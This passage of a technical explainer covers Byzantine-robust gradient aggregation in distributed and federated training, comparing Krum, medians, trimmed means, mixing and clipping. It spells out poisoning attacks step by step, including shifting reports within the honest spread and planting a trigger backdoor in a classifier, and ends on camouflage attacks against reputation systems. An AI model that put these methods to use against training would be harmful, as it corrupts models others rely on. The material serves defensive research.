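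The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards, published Khronos as an informational document rather than a standard. The Network Time Foundation hosts a project site for it, but there is little public evidence of widespread use. Moura, Smaragdakis and Dittrich (2026) tested eight NTP clients and found that the defaults in Windows, Ubuntu and macOS were still vulnerable to attacks that shift the clock.

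## Combining gradients from machines that may be compromised

A computer setting its clock needs only one number from each server, while machines that train an AI model together send vectors of millions of numbers, thousands of times. In distributed training, a central server sends the current model to n machines. Each machine uses its own data to compute a gradient, which shows, for every parameter, how the model's error would change if that parameter increased slightly. The server averages the gradients, moves the parameters a small step in the direction that reduces the error, and sends out the new model. In federated training, the machines are devices such as phones or hospital computers, whose owners keep their data private, so the server cannot check a gradient against the data used to compute it.

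Suppose five machines report 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 100 for one parameter, and the last is Byzantine. The mean is 20.84. As with the thermometers earlier, one false report can move the mean any distance. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) prove in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that every rule that adds up the reports with fixed weights has this weakness. The median is 1.1, and so is the trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest reports.

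Most of the rules below require the designer to choose f, the number of Byzantine machines the rule should withstand. All the guarantees assume that f is less than half of n. In the example, f is 1.

### Picking a group or a center

Minimum-diameter averaging searches every subset of n − f reports for the one whose two most distant members are closest together, then averages that subset. In the example, the tightest four reports run from 0.9 to 1.2, and their mean is 1.05, which is the average of the honest reports. The chosen subset is in effect a guess at which reports are honest. The search soon becomes impractical as the number of machines grows. There are 2,380 such subsets for 17 machines with f = 4, and 17 trillion for 100 machines with f = 10.

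Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues propose, avoids the search by scoring each report separately.

1. For each report, compute the squared distance to every other report.
2. Add up the n − f − 1 smallest of these distances to get the report's score.
3. Output the report with the lowest score.

Here 1.0 and 1.1 both score 0.06, 0.9 and 1.2 score 0.14, and 100 scores more than 29,000. Krum outputs 1.0 or 1.1, depending on the tie-breaking rule. Multi-Krum averages the m reports with the lowest scores, so with m = 4 it gives 1.05. The original Krum counts one neighbor fewer and needs n to be greater than 2f + 2 (*ByzSecAgg*, 2023). *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) shows that the version described here works whenever f is less than n/2.

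Other rules find a center of the reports instead of a group. The coordinate-wise median and the coordinate-wise trimmed mean handle each parameter separately. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the reports, and with a single parameter it is the ordinary median. Each report pulls the geometric median towards itself equally hard however far away it is, so a Byzantine machine gains nothing by moving its report from 2 to 100. The designer doesn't have to choose f for either kind of median.

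*Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) compares how much computation these rules need. In the table, d is the number of parameters, C(n, f) is the number of subsets to search, and ε is the error allowed in computing the geometric median. The table omits constant factors.

| Rule | Output in the example | Running cost |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 20.84 | dn |
| Minimum-diameter averaging | 1.05 | dn² + C(n, f)·n² |
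| Krum | 1.0 or 1.1 | dn² |
| Multi-Krum (m = 4) | 1.05 | dn² |
| Coordinate-wise median | 1.1 | dn |
| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean | 1.1 | dn log n |
| Geometric median | 1.1 | dn + d/ε² |

An adaptive attacker controlling the fifth machine would report a value close to the honest ones, such as 1.29, instead of 100. The tightest four reports would then be 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.29, which span 0.29, while the honest four span 0.30. Minimum-diameter averaging would give about 1.15, which is 0.10 too high. The median and the trimmed mean would stay at 1.1, only 0.05 too high.

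### What goes wrong with many parameters

Suppose three honest machines report the gradients (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), so the server changes nothing, even though every machine reported a nonzero gradient. The mean and the geometric median are both (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). This can happen in a language model if a parameter matters only for a rare word. Most machines have no text containing the word and report zero for that parameter, so the median never updates it.

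Rules based on distance can fail in a different way, by accepting a gradient with a large error in one parameter. Suppose the honest gradients differ from their average by random noise of about 0.01 in each of a million parameters. Each honest gradient is then about 10 away from the average (0.01 times the square root of a million) and about 14.1 away from every other honest gradient. An attacker who knows the average can report it with 9.9 added to a single parameter. This report is slightly closer to the honest gradients than they are to each other, so Krum selects it, and the error in that parameter is 990 times the usual noise.

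A coordinate-wise rule would discard an extreme value, but attackers can shift every parameter slightly instead. Ten attackers among a hundred machines can move the median by about 0.0014 in each parameter, which over a million parameters gives a Euclidean distance of 1.4. This is larger than the random error in the average of the 90 honest gradients, which is about 1.05.

### A guarantee for every possible honest set

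Allouah, Gupta and colleagues measure all these rules by one standard. A rule F is (f, κ)-robust if, for any reports x₁, …, xₙ and every set S of n − f machines,

‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄_S‖² ≤ κ × (1/|S|) Σ_{i∈S} ‖x_i − x̄_S‖²,

where x̄_S is the average report in S. The left side is the squared distance from the output to that average. The right side is κ times the spread of S, which is the mean squared distance of its members from their own average.

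The condition covers every set of n − f machines because the server doesn't know which set is honest. This resembles the earlier requirement that a rule protect every honest set in a collection. Honest reports were identical in that setting, so a rule could be right for all the sets at once, but here the sets have different averages and a rule can only stay close to each of them. The guarantee also holds with fewer than f Byzantine machines.

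With five machines and f = 1, there are five possible honest sets. The median, 1.1, differs from the average of the first four reports by 0.05, and its squared error is 0.2 times their spread. The other four sets contain the report of 100 and have averages near 25.8. The median's squared error is large for these sets, but so is their spread, and the ratio is about 0.33. The plain mean of 20.84 does well for those four sets, but for the first four reports its squared error is 31,000 times the spread, and a larger false report would raise this ratio without limit.

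No rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f). Suppose n = 5 and f = 1, and four machines report 0 while one reports 1. If the four are the honest set, their spread is zero, so the rule must output 0. But the honest set might instead be the 1 and three of the zeros, which have an average of 1/4 and a spread of 3/16. The output of 0 then has a squared error of 1/16, one third of the spread, so κ must be at least 1/3, which equals f/(n − 2f). As f approaches n/2, two possible honest sets may have very few machines in common, and the lowest possible κ grows quickly, reaching 50 when n = 101 and f = 50.

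Allouah, Gupta and colleagues prove that the rules satisfy the definition with these values of κ:

- coordinate-wise trimmed mean: 6f/(n − 2f) × (1 + f/(n − 2f))
- Krum: 6(1 + f/(n − 2f))
- geometric median and coordinate-wise median: 4(1 + f/(n − 2f))²

When Byzantine machines are rare, the first value is close to zero, while the others stay near 6 and 4. An example shows that this difference is real. Suppose half of the honest machines report −1 and half report 1, and a single attacker also reports 1. The median, the geometric median and Krum all output 1, although the honest average is 0. The trimmed mean stays near 0 if there are many machines.

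A rule that satisfies the definition with κ = 2 also satisfies it with κ = 10, so a published value may depend more on the proof than on the rule. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, therefore define κ* as the smallest κ for which a rule satisfies the definition. It equals the largest ratio of squared error to spread over all possible reports and honest sets. They prove upper and lower bounds on κ* for Krum and Multi-Krum. The table combines these with the bounds from Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, for 100 machines, 10 of them Byzantine.

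| Rule | κ* is at least | κ* is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean | 0.125 | 0.84 |
| Multi-Krum (m = 90) | 0.50 | 2.62 |
| Coordinate-wise or geometric median | 1.00 | 5.06 |
| Krum | 1.20 | 6.56 |

Since κ compares squared distances, a value of 0.84 means that the output is at most 0.92 honest standard deviations from the honest average.

The lower bound for Multi-Krum comes from an attack that makes it discard an honest outlier. Suppose four honest machines report −1, 0, 0 and 0, and the attacker reports 0.99. The attacker's value is slightly closer to the zeros than −1 is, so Multi-Krum drops the −1 and keeps the 0.99. It outputs about 0.25, while the honest average is −0.25. Minimum-diameter averaging does the same. The trimmed mean drops both extremes and outputs 0, which roughly halves the error.

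The ranges for Krum and Multi-Krum overlap, so these bounds do not settle which rule is better in the worst case, but a small change to the proof does. Bareilles and colleagues treat the honest reports that Multi-Krum keeps as if they could all deviate from the honest average in the same direction. But the deviations of all honest reports from that average sum to zero, so the total deviation of the kept honest reports can only be as large as that of the discarded ones, of which there are at most f when m = n − f. With this correction, Multi-Krum's upper bound in the table falls from 2.62 to about 0.90, which is below the lower bound for Krum.

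Bareilles and colleagues call their result the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust. Farhadkhani and colleagues had already proved a weaker guarantee for nearly the same rule, bounding the error in terms of the largest distance between any two honest reports. Bareilles and colleagues leave open the exact κ* of the medians and the trimmed mean.

### Honest machines with different data

These guarantees depend on how much the honest gradients differ. In federated training they can differ a lot, because one hospital may treat mostly children and another mostly the elderly. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues assume that the spread of the honest gradients never exceeds some number G². If the server uses an (f, κ)-robust rule for T rounds and keeps the model at which the combined gradient was shortest, the honest machines' average gradient at that model has a squared length of at most

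4κG² + 4LΔ/T.

Here Δ is the difference between the starting model's error and the lowest possible error, and L limits how quickly the gradients change as the model changes. A length of zero would mean that no small change to the model could lower the honest machines' average error. The second term shrinks as training continues, but the first does not.

A better rule could reduce the first term but not eliminate it. Suppose the model is a single number that should equal the average of the honest machines' data. Four machines behave as if their data average 0, and a fifth behaves as if its data average 1. If the fifth is Byzantine, the best model is 0. If one of the other four is Byzantine, the best model is 0.25. The server receives the same reports in both cases, in every round, so it cannot distinguish them. The safest choice, 0.125, is wrong by 0.125 either way. In general, the remaining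 error is at least of order (f/n)G², a result that Allouah, Gupta and colleagues take from Karimireddy, He and Jaggi.

Chance differences between gradients do less lasting harm. Machines usually compute each gradient from a small random batch of their data, so their reports vary from round to round. If each honest machine sends a running average of its recent gradients, much of this noise cancels out. The remaining noise adds less to the error bound as training gets longer, but it can still hide small biases that accumulate over many rounds.

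Differences between the machines' data also reduce the number of attackers that training can tolerate. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, note that a fixed limit G² excludes even least-squares regression, where gradients can differ more as the model moves away from the best solution. They use a more realistic condition that allows for this and show that the breakdown point is then below one half.

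One Byzantine machine among three can hide the direction in which the server should update a parameter. Suppose the machines report gradients of −2, 0 and 2. If the third machine is Byzantine, the honest average is −1 and the server should increase the parameter, but if the first is Byzantine, the honest average is 1 and the server should decrease it.

In this example, the honest gradients have a spread as large as the squared length of their average. If the spread can be B² times that squared length, a rule's squared error can be up to κB² times it. The error must be smaller than the average gradient itself to guarantee the right direction, so κB² has to be below 1. With the lowest possible κ, f/(n − 2f), this requires

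f/n < 1/(2 + B²).

The limit is one half when B is 0 and one third when B is 1, as in the example.

### Mixing each report with its neighbors

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues propose nearest-neighbor mixing, a step that the server can add before any of these rules. It replaces each report with the average of the n − f reports closest to it, including itself. With the reports 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 100, each of the first four becomes 1.05, and the fifth becomes 25.8. This changes the median from 1.1 to 1.05, which is the average of the four honest reports.

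They prove that mixing turns a rule's κ into at most

8f/(n − f) × (κ + 1).

When attackers are rare, this is a large improvement for rules whose κ stays near 4 or 6. With one attacker among 100 machines, the bound for Krum falls from 5.89 to 0.56. With ten, it rises from 6.56 to 6.72, so the formula no longer guarantees any improvement.

The experiments were more encouraging. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues trained a network to recognize handwritten digits on 17 machines, four of them Byzantine, and divided the digits very unevenly among the machines. They tried five known attacks against each rule. The table gives each rule's accuracy under the attack that lowered it most. Without attackers, plain averaging reached 98%. Bucketing, an older method, averages the reports in random groups before applying a rule.

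| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With neighbor mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10% | 36% | 70% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19% | 43% | 75% |
| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean | 27% | 43% | 79% |
| Geometric median | 58% | 40% | 75% |

With ten digits, an accuracy of 10% is no better than guessing. The trimmed mean had the best theoretical guarantee of the four rules, yet on its own it did worse than the geometric median. Mixing improved it greatly, even though its κ already has the best possible order of magnitude. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues suggest that an average-case analysis might explain this, since κ measures only the worst case.

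The figures are each method's highest accuracy at any point in training, which makes every method look somewhat better than it would in use. They also cover only five attacks, and an attacker who knows the server mixes reports could design another. In the earlier example with honest reports of −1, 0, 0 and 0 and an attacker at 0.99, the median without mixing is 0. With mixing, the zeros are mixed with the attacker's report because it is slightly closer to them than the honest −1 is. Four of the five values become about 0.25, so the median is also about 0.25 and its error doubles.

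Mixing takes about dn² operations, the same order as Krum.

### What robustness costs without an attack

A robust rule usually uses honest reports less efficiently than the mean does. If the reports follow a normal distribution with variance σ², the mean of n reports has variance σ²/n. For large n, the variance of the median is 1/(4n × the squared density of the distribution at its center), which equals (π/2)σ²/n. The median therefore needs about 57% more machines to be as accurate as the mean. A mean that trims 10% of the reports from each end needs only 6% more, and one that trims 20% from each end needs 14% more.

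The geometric median's loss shrinks as the number of parameters grows. If the noise is equally strong in all directions, it falls from 27% for two parameters to almost nothing for thousands. The coordinate-wise median still loses 57% in every parameter.

With many parameters, all honest gradients are about equally far from one another, so Krum effectively uses one machine's gradient and discards the rest. Its variance is then about n times that of the mean. Multi-Krum avoids most of this extra variance by averaging up to n − f reported gradients. Bareilles and colleagues cite several experiments in which Multi-Krum was more robust than Krum and trained faster, and they report that practitioners prefer it.

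Trimming introduces more error when honest reports are lopsided. If five honest machines report 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10, the mean is 2, but the trimmed mean is 0. The error would be the same with 500 machines in the same proportions if the same share were trimmed. In a federated system, the machine that reports 10 may be in the only hospital that treats a rare disease.

*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Softmax Regression* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proves an error bound with this property for training a classifier that uses only a few of many features. One term of the bound is proportional to (2β + α)/(1 − 2β), where α is the share of Byzantine machines and β is the share of reports that the server trims from each end. With no attackers and 10% trimmed from each end, the factor is 0.25. The term shrinks as each machine gets more data, but not as more machines are added. The bound allows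 for lopsided reports, so the actual loss is often much smaller.

To save communication, servers often query only some of the machines in each round. This can also weaken the protection, because a small sample may contain too many attackers. If 20% of a large group are Byzantine and the server picks ten at random, at least five of the ten are Byzantine in about 33 of every 1,000 rounds. Malinovskii (2026) proves in *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* that training can tolerate such rounds if the server clips the gradient differences, which limits how much harm one bad round can do.

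### Adding privacy

All the rules so far let the server see each machine's gradient, which can reveal the data behind it. *GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that reconstruct training examples from gradients. One defense is differential privacy, which adds random noise so that the result hardly depends on any one participant. If each machine adds the noise itself, honest gradients become more spread out, and attackers can hide more easily. In the earlier example with noise of 0.01 per parameter, adding privacy noise of 0.03 would make both the spread and the squared error that a given κ allows ten times as large.

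Adding noise once, after combining the gradients, does less damage, but then someone has to combine them without seeing them. Cryptographic methods make this possible, though the sorting and comparing that robust rules require take a lot of computation. *ByzSecAgg* applies such methods to Multi-Krum. Touat and colleagues' system, Giskard, instead finds an approximate coordinate-wise median by counting.

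1. Start with a range that contains all honest values, such as −1 to 1.
2. Ask every machine whether its value is at or below the middle of the range. Each machine answers 1 for yes or 0 for no, in encrypted form.
3. Add up the answers, add random noise, and reveal only the noisy total.
4. Keep the lower half of the range if the total is more than half the number of machines, and otherwise keep the upper half. Repeat until the range is narrow enough.

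Narrowing the range to 0.001 takes 11 steps. A Byzantine machine that answers falsely can change each total by at most one, because the protocol replaces every answer other than 0 or 1 with 0.

The noise has a variance of N/(2ρ), where N is the number of steps and ρ is the permitted loss of privacy. With 11 steps and ρ = 0.1, its standard deviation is 7.4 votes, which hardly matters among 10,000 machines but would often decide the result among 20. A model has many parameters, and the median for each one uses up some of the permitted loss. If 1,000 parameters share ρ equally, the standard deviation rises to about 235 votes, so the method suits very large groups of machines.

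Giskard divides the machines into a tree of small committees so that no machine has to communicate with all the others. Touat and colleagues tested it with up to a million participants and found that its busiest machine sent and received almost 1,000 times less data than the busiest machine in the closest competing system. In exchange, it tolerates only up to a quarter of the machines being Byzantine, while an ordinary median can withstand almost half. The security proof also assumes that the attacker chooses which machines to corrupt before the protocol starts. Because the committees are small, an attacker who could wait until they had formed would need to corrupt only a few machines to take one over.

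## Attacks on training that build up over many rounds

The rules in the previous section limit the error in a single round, but training takes thousands of rounds. Suppose four honest machines report gradients of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 for one parameter, and an attacker reports 0.8. No report looks abnormal, but the median and the trimmed mean are both 1.0, below the honest machines' average of 1.05.

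An error of 0.05 does little harm while the gradient is near 1, because the server still moves the parameter in the right direction. The same error matters more late in training, when the honest average approaches zero. If the honest machines report −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2 and the attacker reports −0.2, both rules output 0, and the server stops adjusting the parameter although the honest average is 0.05. If the gradient changes by 0.01 for each unit the parameter moves, the parameter settles five units from its best value. Further rounds don't help, because the attacker can repeat the same bias every time.

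### Hiding inside the honest spread

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that an attacker can do serious damage by making small changes to every parameter. Early defenses had assumed that serious damage required large changes.

1. Run the training step honestly on the corrupted machines, and use the results to estimate the mean and standard deviation of each parameter across all machines.
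2. Work out how many honest machines he would need on his side to have a majority.
3. Find the largest shift, in standard deviations, at which about that many honest reports should lie even further out.
4. Report the mean plus this shift from every corrupted machine.

An attacker with 24 of 50 machines needs two more for a majority. Baruch and colleagues set his shift at 1.75 standard deviations, because 4% of a normal distribution lies beyond that point and 4% of 50 is two. If two honest reports lie further out, the attacker's value is the median. But only 26 of the machines are honest, so on average just one of them will be that far out. *SoK*, a benchmark of attacks and defenses by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), gives a version of the formula that divides by the number of honest machines, which lowers the shift to about 1.4.

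The attacker doesn't need to see the honest machines' data or know the server's rule. Baruch and colleagues sent the same reports against the trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan. Bulyan uses Krum repeatedly to select a group of reports, then averages the values nearest the median in each parameter. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 51 machines, about 20% of them corrupted, and the attack used a shift of one standard deviation. Without an attack, the classifier's accuracy was 59.6%. The reported falls must be percentages of that figure, since accuracy cannot drop by 66 points from 59.6%.

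| Rule | Reported fall in accuracy | Implied accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 28% | 43% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | 33% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 29% |
| Krum | 66% | 20% |

The plain average did best because it dilutes the attack. If a fifth of the machines shift their reports by one standard deviation, the average moves by only 0.2 standard deviations, while Krum may select an attacker's report outright. Krum lost a third of its accuracy when only 5% of the machines were corrupted. The plain average still isn't safe, because one enormous report can ruin it.

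An attacker can also stay within the spread of honest updates while planting a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when an input contains a chosen trigger. In another test, Baruch and colleagues trained the classifier to give a wrong label to any image with a bright square in one corner. Under the trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan, it mislabeled more than 80% of such images, while its accuracy on ordinary images fell only to between 52% and 56%. Someone training a model for a new task might not notice this drop.

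### Reversing the direction of progress

A rule's output can be close to the honest average and still point in the wrong direction. *Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) gives an example with honest gradients of −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1, and two attackers who report −4 and −2. The median is −0.1, which is within the range of the honest gradients but has the opposite sign to their average, so the server moves the parameter away from its best value.

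The attack becomes easier as training succeeds, because the average gradient shrinks while the random noise in each machine's gradient remains. Xie and colleagues prove that attackers who control 12 of 25 machines can reverse the median's expected direction once the average gradient in every parameter is below about 0.29 standard deviations of that noise.

Attackers can get by with a smaller lie against Krum. Suppose the honest gradients are 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, and three attackers all report −0.1. Their reports match one another and are close to the lowest honest ones, so the original Krum selects −0.1, although the honest average is 0.22. The version described earlier, which counts one more neighbor, would select 0, and the parameter would not move.

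Xie and colleagues tested both attacks on CIFAR-10 with 25 machines, starting after the model had already made some progress. They report training curves rather than a single accuracy loss. Training with the median failed when 12 machines reported a negative multiple of the honest average, and stalled when they reported zero. Krum failed when 11 machines reported a small negative multiple but withstood a large one. These tests were severe because nearly half the machines were Byzantine, compared with about a fifth in the tests by Baruch and colleagues.

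*Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) presents both attacks in the same form, in which the attacker reports an estimate of the true gradient plus a multiple of some shift. The shift is the standard deviation of each parameter in the attack by Baruch and colleagues, and the negative of the gradient in the one by Xie and colleagues. In the second attack, a multiple of 1.1 makes the report equal to minus one tenth of the gradient.

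### Why a rule without memory cannot recover

The median, the trimmed mean and Krum would give the same output if someone shuffled the reports among the machines in every round. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) proves that no rule with this property can guarantee reaching the best model, however long training lasts.

A simple example with 1,000 machines shows why. The model is a single number x, and the server considers two cases.

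- All the machines are honest. In each round, a machine's gradient is x − 20 with probability 0.05 and x otherwise. The average gradient is x − 1, so the best model is 1.
- Only 900 machines are honest, and they always report x, so the best model is 0. In each round, the attacker draws a random number that follows the same distribution as the count of "x − 20" reports in the first case. He makes that many of his 100 machines report x − 20, and the rest report x.

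The server receives the same mixture of reports in both cases. (The attacker could need more than 100 machines to copy the first case exactly, but the chance of this is negligible.) Any answer is therefore wrong by at least one half in one of the cases, even after a million rounds.

A server that records which machine sent each value can tell the cases apart. After 100 rounds, about six of the 1,000 machines in the first case would never have reported x − 20, compared with at least 900 in the second.

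Karimireddy and colleagues prove that the remaining error can be at least of order

δσ²/μ,

where δ is the share of Byzantine machines, σ² is the variance of an honest gradient, and μ measures how steeply the model's error rises away from the best model. The error persists as the number of machines grows. It disappears only if there are no attackers or no noise, and it has no upper limit as μ approaches zero.

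Memory helps only if the attacker must keep the same machines. If he could corrupt a different 100 machines each round, he could spread the unusual reports over all 1,000, and the impossibility result would apply to every rule. Xie and colleagues allow such changes in their model. Karimireddy and colleagues assume a fixed set. They suggest registering all participants in advance so that an attacker cannot return under a new name, which is easier in a data center than among millions of phones.

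### Running averages and clipping

As a remedy, Karimireddy and colleagues propose that each machine keep a running average and that the server limit how far any report can pull its estimate. One round works as follows.

1. The server sends the current model to all machines.
2. Each machine computes a gradient g from a small random batch of its data and updates its running average m to (1 − β)g + βm. This average is known as momentum, and a β closer to 1 gives it a longer memory.
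3. Each machine sends m to the server instead of g.
4. The server subtracts its own estimate from the previous round from each report. If a difference is longer than a limit τ, the server shortens it to τ without changing its direction.
5. The server averages these differences and adds the result to its previous estimate.
6. It uses the new estimate to update the model.

Steps 4 and 5 are called centered clipping. Suppose the previous estimate is 1.0, τ is 0.3, and the machines report 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 100. The differences from the previous estimate are −0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 99, and clipping reduces the last to 0.3. Their average is then 0.1, so the new estimate is 1.1. One attacker among five can move the estimate by at most 0.06, however large the attacker's report is.

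Clipping does nothing about a report of 0.8, which is within the limit. The estimate is then 1.0, exactly as with a plain average. The running averages deal with this attack, because random noise partly cancels over time while a consistent bias does not. If each honest gradient has a standard deviation of σ and its noise is independent from round to round, the running average eventually has a standard deviation of

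σ × √((1 − β)/(1 + β)).

The next table, which treats the underlying gradient as constant, shows how this limits an attacker who stays within 1.5 honest standard deviations.

| β | Honest standard deviation | Attacker's largest shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no averaging) | σ | 1.5σ |
| 0.9 | 0.23σ | 0.34σ |
| 0.99 | 0.07σ | 0.11σ |
| 0.999 | 0.02σ | 0.03σ |

In the opening example, the honest gradients have a standard deviation of 0.11. With β = 0.99, the honest running averages would have a standard deviation of about 0.008, and a report of 0.8 would be more than 30 standard deviations from their center.

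A running average with a long memory includes gradients that the machine computed for older versions of the model, so the server has to take smaller steps to keep them relevant. Averaging also removes only chance differences between gradients, so an attacker can still hide among the lasting differences that arise when machines hold different data. Karimireddy and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that every honest machine's gradient has the same expected value.

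They tested the remedy on CIFAR-10 with 25 machines, using 11 attackers for the attack by Xie and colleagues and five for the others. Momentum generally improved every rule they tried, and centered clipping did best in almost all the tests. Without momentum, all the robust rules, including centered clipping, lost considerable accuracy under the attack by Baruch and colleagues.

Clipping keeps every report, so it also avoids some mistakes that occur even without attackers. In a test on handwritten digits where each digit was half as common as the one before, Krum and the two kinds of median learned only the two most common digits, which made up 75% of the data, while centered clipping also learned the rare ones.

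### What the guarantee says

For a rule whose squared error in one round is at most cδ times the mean squared distance between two honest reports, Karimireddy and colleagues bound the squared length of the average honest gradient. Averaged over T rounds with n machines, it is at most of order

√((σ²/T)(1/n + cδ)(LΔ + cδσ²)) + LΔ/T + (σ²/T)(1/n + cδ).

As before, Δ is the starting model's excess error and L limits how quickly gradients change. The second term reflects the distance that training has to cover, and the third reflects noise. Both shrink in proportion to 1/T, but the first term shrinks only as 1/√T, so it dominates in long training runs. All three approach zero, which no rule without memory can guarantee.

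In the factor 1/n + cδ, the first part is the noise left after averaging n honest machines, and the second reflects how far the noise lets attackers shift the result. Adding machines reduces only the first part. Without attackers, going from 25 machines to 1,000 reduces the leading term by 84%. If a tenth of the machines are Byzantine and c is 1, the same increase reduces the square root of this factor by only 15%.

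For centered clipping, the proof gives c = 4,000 and covers at most 10% Byzantine machines. At 10%, the bound allows the server's estimate to miss the honest average by 20 times the typical distance between two honest reports. Karimireddy and colleagues did not try to optimize these constants. Their experiments used 20% and 44% Byzantine machines, which is more than the proof covers.

Variance reduction makes training converge faster. Each machine computes gradients for the current and previous models on the same batch, then uses the difference to update its running average. The bound then shrinks in proportion to T^(−2/3). Cutting the bound to a tenth takes about 32 times as many rounds, compared with 100 times under ordinary momentum, although each round requires an additional gradient. Malinovskii's clipping method, mentioned earlier, also uses variance reduction.

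Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026), in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, separate the effect of noise from the effect of different data. They treat the output of an (f, κ)-robust rule as the honest average gradient plus a limited error, which lets them reuse existing results about optimization with inexact gradients. Suppose machines compute exact gradients from all their data, and the spread of the honest gradients is at most G² plus B² times the squared length of their average. After K rounds with step size η, the model's excess error is at most

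(1 − ημ(1 − κB²))ᴷ × Δ + κG²/(μ(1 − κB²)).

The first term is the part of the starting error that training has not yet removed. The second is permanent and comes from differences between the honest machines' data. If κB² is one half, attackers cut the speed at which the first term shrinks by about half and double the size of the second. With a good enough rule, the permanent error is within a constant factor of the lowest error any method can guarantee.

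The server can achieve this without recording who sent what. Gaucher and colleagues note that once gradients are noisy, the server needs identities to reach the lowest possible error. Memory therefore protects against attacks hidden in noise, but it can't remove the error caused by differences between participants' data.

They also study accelerated methods, for which the number of rounds grows with the square root of the condition number L/μ rather than with L/μ itself. If L/μ is 10,000, this reduces the factor from 10,000 to 100. But κB² must then be at most about 0.01, whereas ordinary gradient descent only needs it to be below 1, so faster training tolerates fewer attackers or requires more similar data. Earlier analyses had a stricter limit of 0.0001.

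### Tests against attacks tuned to the defense

A defense that withstands one attack may still fail against another. Krum passed its original test, in which attackers sent large reversed gradients, but failed when Xie and colleagues sent small ones. The median had passed a test with wrongly labeled training data. Xie and colleagues' own attack put all the false gradients on one side of the honest ones, but they suspect the mislabeled data had put them on both sides.

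Centered clipping also did well against the two older attacks, but Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues (2022) argue in *Byzantines can also Learn from History* that these results gave a "false sense of security". Clipping measures each report's distance from the server's previous estimate, which an attacker can work out from the models the server sends. Their attack uses this estimate to avoid clipping, and it lowered accuracy by up to 33% in image classification tests. They also propose a new defense and show that it withstands their attack and the existing ones, but an attack designed against the new defense might still succeed.

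Zhang and colleagues complain that researchers usually test each defense separately and against few attacks. Their benchmark includes 17 defenses and 15 attacks, some of which target a particular kind of rule. One attack adjusts its strength until Krum selects the false report. Another shifts the false report as far as possible while keeping it no further from any honest report than the two most distant honest reports are from each other.

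Current tests often adapt the strength of an attack to the defense. *ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui et al., 2025), a software library for such tests, tries a range of strengths for the attacks of Baruch et al. and Xie et al. It keeps the strength that moves the rule's output furthest from the honest average. *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning* (2025) tunes the same two attacks in the same way to test its defense.

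González and colleagues report a rule's lowest accuracy across all the attacks that the user lists, because results vary widely between attacks. In one example with ten honest machines, two attackers and very uneven data, the trimmed mean, applied after clipping and neighbor mixing, did well against the tuned version of the attack by Baruch and colleagues but worse against two others. The score again uses the highest accuracy at any point in training, so it may not reflect later damage.

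Tuning an attack's strength doesn't change its form, and the largest error in one round isn't always the most harmful. In the example with honest gradients of −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, two attackers can move the median to −0.1 or to 0.3. Both values are equally far from the honest average of 0.1, but only −0.1 reverses the direction of training. A fully adaptive attacker would choose reports for their effect on the final model, but simulating such an attacker takes far more computation.

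Recent tests also show how much a rule's results depend on which attacks are included. In *LiBRA*, a 2026 comparison of ways to select machines for federated training, two attackers used label flipping, backdoors triggered by one or nine pixels, and another targeted attack. Krum and Multi-Krum admitted no attacker in any of the 90 rounds examined for each attack, while Bulyan admitted an attacker in 24 rounds of the one-pixel attack. Krum had done worst against the attack by Baruch and colleagues, which *LiBRA* does not include. Outside federated training, *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) raised an attack's success on a protected network layer from 0% to 100% by changing one step. It warns that even when an unchanged attack fails, an adaptive one may still succeed.

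Remembering past reports can help in practice. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Fire Detection with a Rotating Coordinator* (2026) tests a rule that adds up each machine's deviations over a long period and evicts a machine when the total passes a threshold. With five cameras, one of them compromised, the rule took about six rounds to evict an attacker using the method of Xie and colleagues. Without an attack, its accuracy was within 0.4 percentage points of Krum's. It caught a stealthier attack only above a certain strength. The attacker in these tests could not see the honest gradients. An attacker who knew the threshold could deviate more slowly, or behave well until a deviation was worth the risk of eviction.

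## Recommendations over time from users who may earn trust and then abuse it

An app store that judges new apps every day can compare old reports with what it later learned about the apps, and give more weight to accounts with good records. An attacker can exploit this by reporting truthfully until he has something to gain from a lie. Suppose the store uses the log-odds vote and estimates each account's accuracy from its past reports. A criminal opens an account and reports on 100 apps in which he has no stake, getting 99 right. The account then has a weight of 4.60, enough to outvote five ordinary accounts that are each right 70% of the time. He next vouches for his own malware. After the store discovers the lie, the account has still been right 99 times out of 101, so its weight falls only to 3.90, enough to outvote four ordinary accounts.

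The true reports cost the criminal nothing, and they look exactly like the reports of an honest user. Researchers call this a camouflage attack.

### How much harm camouflage does

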